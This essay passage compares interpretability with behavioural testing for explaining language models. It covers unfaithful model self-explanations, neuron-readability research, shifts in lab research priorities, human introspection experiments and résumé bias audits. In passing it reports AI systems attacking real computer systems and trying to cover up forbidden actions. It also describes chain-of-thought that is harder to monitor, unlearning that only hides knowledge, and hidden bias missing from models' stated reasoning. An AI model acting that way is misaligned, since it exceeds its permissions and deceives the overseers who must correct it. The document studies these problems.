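The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers had traced the two parallel routes instead, so the model's explanation was not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process.

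Checking the answers would not have exposed the mismatch, because both methods give 95. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted how strongly each feature responded. Features for an approximate total appeared as diagonal stripes, and features for last digits appeared as regular grids. Varying the inputs helped the researchers find out what the features do, but they needed white-box access to see the features respond.

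Changing the features confirmed the account only roughly. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied addition in language models and described a version of the Clock method. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two descriptions as broadly compatible, but it is not yet clear which divides up the computation more simply.

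The last-digit feature also appeared where nobody would think to test addition, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* for which the model had to supply the year. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature that adds 6 and 9 with one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Testing only sums would not have shown that the same part of the model helps to date journal articles.

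Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The prompts were mostly short, with simple answers. These results fall far short of an account that is accurate on every input, but they are better than the "roughly nonexistent" returns critics describe. In the Texas experiment, for example, the researchers predicted the effect of a change that could be made only inside the model.

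### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers built these substitutes because they thought individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpreted. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they were largely mistaken. In 2019, Cammarata helped find the original example of superposition, a network that seemed to hide a car detector among neurons for dogs. On re-examination, no later part of the network read out the supposedly hidden information.

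In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that, by its most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable.

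Some of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from how a job is defined. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata counts such offshoots as growth of the same job, while a stricter judge might count three jobs. The essay describes its account as a working hypothesis and its percentages as tentative. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the optimistic answer.

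In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons represent a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. A year earlier, Ameisen and colleagues had found that their own features were clearly better than neurons on every measure they used, so the result may depend on the model and the method.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, known as experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from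 random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off.

Telling relevant text from random text is a fairly easy test. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would score well but miss the tornadoes, the kind of rare case that the compression argument predicts will be lost.

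In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact.

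In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that in practical tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons were more useful for examining "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and neurons helped to show how. Such a model could pass an ordinary test while still holding the information.

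Even if nearly every neuron is readable, a model may use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron description per second, a person would need more than three days to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest model. Explaining one output may take far fewer neurons, as it does in a trimmed attribution graph, but the explanation is then incomplete.

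Another objection concerns the texts that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in new situations, and proposes testing whether an explanation is more informative than just reading the prompt. The post lists inputs that could reveal a failure, including gibberish, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Cammarata may be right about the neurons, but a list of named neurons does not yet predict how a model will behave over a long task or on inputs like these, so it may still be far from explaining the model.

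### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Neel Nanda, lead author on the addition-network study, now heads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed with the progress of that work, including their own, and wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach".

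They gave several technical reasons. Superposition remained a problem, especially across layers. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools left a significant error that showed no sign of going away. Switching off part of a model often gives unclear results because other parts compensate. Modern models also write long chains of thought, use tools and respond to the results, so explaining a single step leaves most of the process unexplained.

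Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed the team in practice. The team had expected classifiers built from readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders did help discover things nobody was looking for, such as models choosing rhymes in advance. The team decided this was useful, but not enough to justify how much work the field was putting into them.

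They now judge a method by whether it helps with a specific task, and they try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the chain of thought. One test of understanding they suggest is to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. This test varies the input, and they see little difference between designing a careful edit to a prompt and a careful change to a model's activations. They described full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, went further and called the most ambitious version "probably dead".

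A long-standing sceptic welcomed the announcement and called the outcome foreseeable. Another commenter objected that major discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that judging interpretability against black-box methods that need fewer resources favours whichever method wins the comparison, whether or not it produces understanding.

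Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, ten days after the posts by Shone and Dunlap. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of description, and Anthropic researchers already have tools for this. One, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations into ordinary text.

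One reason Lindsey gives is that black-box methods may be getting weaker. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than a predecessor's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only their outputs will miss more of it.

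The other main reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know how the model reasoned and what in its situation led to the decision. They can test the situation's influence by changing details and running the model again. Lindsey's team is turning to tools that inspect a model's activations to find reasoning it never wrote down.

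## Judging human reasoning without knowing the brain

People, too, leave out causes when they explain their decisions. Psychologists discovered this without examining anyone's brain, by changing the situation, watching what people chose, and comparing the choices with the reasons people gave. These experiments are a large part of the case for calling human reasoning as opaque as a neural network's. Some researchers want to apply the same method to AI.

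### Choices that people explained wrongly

The best-known result was an accidental finding from research on the influence of smell. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe two experiments that they presented to passers-by as consumer surveys. In one, 52 people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. The other, larger survey, of 378 people, also found a preference for the right-hand side, but its result is less clear-cut because the four nightgowns on display were different.

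In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to influence a later answer. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cases, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

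Comparing students who had and had not learned a pair shows that the pairs affected answers, but not which students they affected. If 20 out of 100 students say "Tide" after learning the pair, about 10 of them would have said it anyway. The experiment can't show which 10, so a student who attributes the answer to the box may be right.

People also credited things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker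 would, by applying general ideas about what influences people. On this view, whether an explanation is right depends on how noticeable and plausible the true cause is.

They acknowledged that they had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

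Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed slightly more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces looked less alike. Independent raters found the explanations for the switched photographs just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for the photographs people had actually chosen.

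Some people defended the choice with a feature that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect when they secretly swapped samples of jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and they missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

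By making the stockings identical, Nisbett and Wilson found something that did affect the choice, at least across the group. Johansson and colleagues instead changed what happened after the choice, which can prove a reason false without finding the true one. For example, someone who picked a blonde woman cannot have picked her for her dark hair, but the experiment does not show the actual reason. However, this method can detect a false reason given by a single person. Johansson and colleagues point out that the earlier studies could detect a mismatch only in the pattern of a whole group's answers.

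### How much people do know

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute what the stockings show. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems no worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, the shopper switches every time and ends up with the pair on the right. The shopper compared quality at each step, so "quality" is an accurate account of the decision. Position mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks credit this argument to a 1978 paper by Smith and Miller, and compare the shopper to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process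 itself.

Even if this is right, the shopper's explanation and the experimenter's answer different questions. "I compared the quality" describes the last step in the shopper's mind, while "Shoppers usually choose the pair on the right" helps predict what the next shopper will do. The difference matters a good deal in cases of discrimination. A lender who is quicker to doubt the income figures of black applicants could honestly say that doubtful income was the reason for a refusal. That would be true, but it would leave out what the applicant most needs to know, which is that race affected how the lender judged the figures.

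The best recent evidence that people understand their own choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, which the researchers varied from one choice to the next. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also worked out which weights best accounted for the participants' choices. For example, if someone keeps choosing the larger home whatever its kitchen is like, size must have a high weight. This method applies input variation to people and needs no information about the brain.

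The two sets of weights agreed well. Their average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. Morris and colleagues then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is evidence that people know more about their own choices than an onlooker does.

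These findings need some qualification. In the studies of homes, about half of the participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the average was still at least 0.75 without them. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. They were less good at naming the method they had used to combine the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with about 17% for guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more self-aware were no more accurate, so a listener has no easy way to tell whether a particular speaker is accurate.

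These results can be reconciled with the stockings study. Participants had the attributes of each home listed in front of them and weighed them deliberately, whereas no shopper would think of position as a feature of the stockings. People seem to report well on factors they knowingly consider, but badly on those they do not notice or would not think relevant. If so, self-report is least reliable for hidden bias, which is often what an investigator wants to find.

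### What courts, employers and examiners rely on

Institutions have long relied on human judgement without knowing what goes on in the brain, and most do not simply take people's word for their reasons. Courts expect judges to give reasons partly because the losing side needs to know the basis of a decision to appeal against it. A higher court can then check whether the law supports those reasons without settling whether they actually led the judge to the decision. Lawyers can also compare the decision with earlier ones in similar cases. Examiners set problems that students have not seen before and ask for the working as well as the answer. Employers look at qualifications and past work, and can dismiss people who do the job badly.

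Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, distinguish two types of check on decision-makers. Accreditation establishes that someone has the right qualifications, while repeated performance audits establish that they do the work properly. Zerilli and colleagues think that sensitive decisions such as parole call for both, and that machines can go through equivalent checks, with certification before purchase and regular independent reviews afterwards.

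The system for checking judges' reasoning has large gaps. In the common-law countries that Zerilli and colleagues discuss, many appeals need the higher court's permission. Higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, because the trial judge saw the witness in person. Even though judges are supervised unusually closely, their stated reasons can hide the real ones. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search through past cases for something to justify it. A review that Zerilli and colleagues cite also found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree.

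Liability is the hardest of these checks to apply to a machine. People who make serious mistakes risk disgrace, fines or prison, and an AI system does not. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them astray, so punishment brings people up to a standard that machines already meet. This argument was reasonable in 2018 for software that scores parole cases or insurance applications. It is much less convincing now that AI agents have attacked real computer systems despite lacking human motives.

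### Why people feel that they understand a judge

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, based partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and nobody could find out how it had assessed him. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) retell the case in *The Human Black-Box* and ask why people object less when a judge makes the same kind of assessment in private.

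They suspected that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. In three experiments, each with about 400 online participants, they asked how well people understood the way a human expert or an algorithm does a job, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the participants first had to explain in detail how the expert or algorithm reaches a decision. The averages come from Bonezzi and colleagues:

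| Decision-maker | Understanding, without explaining first | Understanding, after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

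Trying to explain lowered people's confidence in every case, but much more for the human experts. This removed most of the difference between human and machine, although a noticeable part remained for recruiters.

A further experiment suggested why. The researchers told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. Trying to give an explanation lowered the first group's sense of understanding a judge by 1.38 points and the second group's by 0.48. The groups did not differ reliably when the decision-maker was an algorithm. People apparently imagine how they would do the job and assume that the judge does it the same way. Participants were also less overconfident about understanding a radiologist when they first had to list differences between themselves and the radiologist.

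The experiments are good evidence that people are too confident that they understand human decision-makers. They do not establish that people and algorithms are equally hard to predict, because the ratings measure how well people feel they understand. Someone who fails to describe a recruiter's method can still predict whom the recruiter will hire.

### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues think this kind of overconfidence has led regulators to ask more of machines than of people. Their alternative draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance explains it through physics and chemistry. The design stance explains it through what the parts are for and how they work together, as when a child knows what each button on a video recorder is meant to do. The intentional stance explains it through beliefs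 and desires. For example, Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had spent too much that week and wanted to save for a house. A complete record of her brain states would be far longer and of no use to a friend who wondered why she had not come out.

They argue that people justify decisions to one another in this last way, whether the decision concerns a night out or a prison sentence. People ask why one thing happened and not another, and want to know the few factors that mattered. AI systems now make or support the same sorts of decisions, so the same sort of explanation should be enough. A longer and more technical one may even make the decision harder to understand. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and disagree only about its form. They criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which held that AI should not make decisions with a substantial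 impact on someone's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation, even if this requirement delays the use of neural networks.

They do think that both people and machines should have to meet a higher standard when more is at stake. They also think that holding AI to a higher standard than people would probably be justified if it becomes far more accurate and less discriminatory than they are.

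They want something fairly modest from a machine. One of their examples, taken from other researchers, is telling a driver that they would have got the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. This explanation is behavioural and mentions no beliefs or desires, so the comparison with Mary is loose. The driver learns what to change but not why the insurer's model counts night driving against people.

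Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, stress that Dennett's intentional stance applies only where it successfully predicts behaviour. We can legitimately say that a system "believes" something only if this helps predict what the system will do next. A plausible reason must therefore also hold up when the inputs change. Experiments are needed to show whether language models' explanations of themselves do so.

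Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them. Critics have attacked both premises.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that AI systems can be less transparent than people. When people give a reason, they commit themselves to it. A recruiter who turns someone down for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone equally inexperienced, so she has a motive to apply the rule from then on. Even if experience had nothing to do with her first decision, it may well affect the next one, which would make her explanation more accurate than it was when she gave it.

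In later versions of the photograph experiment, people who chose between the same two faces again tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled people about how they had answered a question. Many accepted the false answer as their own and still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one program makes the decision and another explains it. Suppose the first program predicts who will reoffend from ethnicity, but the second attributes the prediction to age because the two are correlated in the records. Because the explanation has no effect on the first program, it will stay wrong until a person notices and corrects it.

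The argument is reasonable, but it concerns future decisions. If the lender in Norvig's example used collateral to hide a racist refusal, a new habit of checking collateral may help later applicants. It would not help the person already refused, and it makes the original reason harder to uncover. Peters also notes that others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, and infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. But an applicant usually sees only one decision, which isn't enough to reveal an inconsistency. Researchers have had to send employers matched applications to find out whether employers treat similar people alike.

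Language models do not fit neatly into the contrast either. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and what it has written becomes part of its input. A reason given early in a conversation could therefore influence later answers, somewhat as a person's commitment does. But while a human recruiter remembers what she told the last applicant, the model's weights do not change, so nothing carries over to the next conversation unless someone supplies a record of the earlier one.

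### What designers can inspect and change

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept, at least for the sake of argument, that machines can give reasons as good as people's, but they deny that such reasons are all anyone should ask for. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system that controlled the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor failed and sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That description is true in its way, but it is useless to an engineer trying to prevent another crash, who needs to know that the design let one faulty sensor bring down the aircraft.

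Günther and Kasirzadeh concede that human behaviour sometimes calls for the same kind of explanation. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than a wish to insult people does. But scientists can rarely explain human behaviour this way, because they know too little about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions. Engineers usually know much more about how an algorithm is built, and they can change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people bear more responsibility for what their algorithms do than for what other people do. They argue that algorithms should by default be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, even where that is more than anyone could ask of a person.

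The aircraft example is less of a problem for behavioural testing than it seems. An engineer could have fed the controller a false reading in a simulator, with everything else unchanged, and watched it push the nose down. Knowing the design makes this an obvious test to run. Developers know much less about how a language model works, so its design suggests far fewer tests. "As transparent as is feasible" therefore requires much less of a language model than of a flight controller, though it still requires some transparency. Researchers can change a model's features, as in the Texas experiment, and get a kind of evidence they can't get from a judge.

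### Stable, uniform and safe

Hill is willing to grant that humans and AI systems are equally transparent, but argues that they differ in the part nobody can see. Hill considers human opacity stable, uniform and comparatively safe, because human brains evolved slowly, in similar environments, and work in much the same way from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their developers give them. Even if nobody understands a human official's brain, the official will not respond to an instruction by turning the universe into paper clips. Some researchers fear that an AI system might do something of that kind, and its ability to give sensible-sounding reasons would not reassure them.

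Hill makes the same point about discrimination. People will go on being racist in ways that others have learned to recognise, while an AI system might be racist in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill would not trust new kinds of human beings with decisions either, if they varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems do. The stricter standard therefore depends on how well people know a type of decision-maker.

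People know roughly which dangers to expect from one another and have built institutions around them. That is a more accurate description than "safe", given how many wars people have fought. Hill's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one it reaches. It gives a reason to want more evidence about AI systems than about people, but that evidence could come from more extensive testing as well as from looking inside the systems.

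### Predicting what nobody has seen

Judging people by their conduct works as well as it does partly because of this shared human nature. Predicting unseen behaviour from observed behaviour assumes that the two are connected, and a great deal of experience supports that assumption about people. A driving examiner who has watched a learner stop at several red lights does not check whether the learner would also stop at one with a small sticker on it, because no competent driver would be confused by the sticker. An examiner testing an image classifier would have to check, because even smaller changes can make one fail.

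Similarly, a pupil who answers 95 to 36 + 59 and explains carrying the 1 has given good evidence of knowing the method and being able to use it on other sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same explanation, although it had worked out the sum differently. The model may well add as reliably as the pupil, but a teacher expects the pupil to be reliable on the assumption that anyone who explains the method this way must be using it, and that assumption does not hold for the model.

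This mistake is especially tempting with language models because they learn from human writing and explain themselves in human terms. Participants in Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments assumed that judges think as they themselves do and were less inclined to assume this of an algorithm, but the algorithms in those experiments did not talk. People may well make the same assumption about a system that discusses its reasons in fluent English, with much less to support it than they have for a judge.

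In one respect, behaviour is a better guide to AI than to people. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a test of one copy is evidence about every other copy that runs with the same settings and instructions. By contrast, we learn little about one judge by studying another. The advantage lasts only until the developer releases a new version, which has almost no track record.

A person's reasons and conduct are informative because that person resembles others whom people already know. The proposal to judge AI as people judge one another leaves out this premise, and judgments of an AI system need another basis. Testers can try a much wider range of inputs, including ones that would be pointless to try on a human being, and repeat the tests for each new version. Looking inside the system can also help by showing whether the same process handles tested and untested cases. For example,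 Haiku uses the same feature for sums and for the dates of journal articles.

How much of this is necessary depends on the job. A lender's model that receives the same form from every applicant will mostly get cases like those testers can construct, so they can learn a lot about it without assuming that it thinks like a loan officer. The missing premise matters most for an agent that can write software, use the internet and act on its own for days, because it will keep encountering situations no tester has tried.

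## Résumé tests of employers and of language models

Researchers have given employers and language models nearly the same test. They send job applications that differ in one signal, such as the applicant's name, and compare the replies. This paired test is a form of input variation.

### Two experiments on employers

For the best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. The résumés in a pair differed, since an employer would probably have noticed copies. But the same résumé sometimes had a white name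 and sometimes a Black one, so differences in quality evened out over thousands of applications.

Of the 2,435 résumés with white names, 9.65% led to a callback for an interview, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points. An applicant with a white name had to apply for about 10 jobs to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name for about 15.

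Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

This study was large enough to compare companies. Kline and his co-authors concluded that 23 of them discriminated against Black applicants, and only about one of those 23 findings should be wrong. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had nearly the same average chance of a reply, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average difference of zero therefore does not show that a factor never matters.

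### Why one rejection proves nothing

In Boston and Chicago, 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Out of every 1,000 résumés with Black names, about 936 got no callback, and about 904 would have got none with white names. These applicants therefore lost about 32 callbacks because of their names but, as with the students who named Tide, the data can't be used to tell which people were affected. The same arithmetic underlies Norvig's point about single loan refusals in the Computerworld report.

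A difference between two groups can also arise by luck. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary if researchers repeated the experiment many times. For two callback rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* résumés, it is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

With rates of 0.0965 and 0.0645 and *n* = 2,435, the standard error is 0.0078, or 0.78 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured difference, which here gives a range of 1.7 to 4.7 points. Zero is well outside that range, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With only 100 résumés in each group, the standard error would have been 3.8 points, and a gap of 3.2 points would have been very weak evidence of a real difference.

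The formula treats every application as independent, although several went to the same employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that their result still held when they allowed for this. In the larger study, sending several applications for each job made the estimate more precise. For the gap of 2.05 points, the formula would give a standard error of 0.30 points, but Kline and colleagues report 0.17. Their figure is smaller because some employers contact almost everyone and others almost no one, and comparing applicants for the same job removes much of that variation.

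### What else a name can signal

A name may also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little connection between a first name's callback rate and the average education of mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and found no reliable difference in employers' responses to first names within a group. If employers had been responding mainly to class, their responses should have differed between names with different class associations. Race is therefore the more likely explanation, though these checks could have missed a small effect of class.

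Language models need their own checks, because they may associate names with different things. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that four models identified the intended race from a name every time. One of them rated 93% of the Black names as lower in status, while another rated none that way. A test that changes only the name could therefore measure mostly the effect of race in one model and the combined effect of race and class in another. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise notes that a name rarely points to "one clean attribute".

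The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a subtler objection in the 1990s. A résumé covers only part of what employers care about, and they have to form an impression of the rest. Suppose these impressions are equally favourable to groups A and B on average, but vary more for A, with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1. Employers call back anyone whose total score is above a fixed bar. If researchers send résumés 2 points below the bar, about 16% of group A and 2% of group B will get a callback. If they send résumés 2 points above it, the figures are 84% and 98%, so the same employers would seem to favour A in the first test and B in the second.

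The Boston and Chicago experiment used résumés of two quality levels, and those with white names got more callbacks at both. The callback rates were 10.79% against 6.70% for the stronger résumés, and 8.50% against 6.19% for the weaker ones. But even the stronger résumés got a callback only about one time in ten, so the experiment did not test candidates who were comfortably above the threshold for a callback. The measured gap is real, since employers did respond to the names, but Heckman and Siegelman's objection means that it could be larger, smaller or even reversed for applicants unlike those in the test.

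### Realistic details changed the result for models

In the simplest version of the test, researchers give a language model a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate. Earlier studies found that telling the model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got the same result using simple prompts with 111 real résumés from information technology. The interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models they tested.

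They then kept the instruction not to discriminate but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief written reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the settings, the largest gap was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

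Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's page caused the change, but removing them made little difference. Heckman and Siegelman's point may explain part of the change. With the simple prompts, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap. With the added details, they accepted between 40% and 83%, so more candidates were close to the threshold for acceptance, where a small preference can change the decision.

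Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex in any setting with a significant gap. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. It described her skills from government work as transferable, but counted his mainly military and government experience against him. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who read it alone, so the problem was visible only when the two were compared, as with the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them.

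### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks had white-box access to the four open models, so they also tried to remove the bias from inside them. They used a separate set of invented scenarios to find out how each model represents race and sex.

1. They ran the model on texts about white people and on texts about Black people, and averaged the activations at each layer.
2. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction that corresponds to race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.
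3. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along each direction. For example, if the two groups averaged 4 and 2 on the race direction, every candidate got a 3. Everything else about the activations stayed the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. The models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit seems to have had other effects too, because in the realistic setting the share of candidates that one model accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, an increase that looks too large to come only from evening out the groups.

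The paired test revealed bias that the written reasoning had left out, and access to the activations let Karvonen and Marks correct it. They then needed the paired test again to find out whether the correction had worked.

### What tests of newer models found

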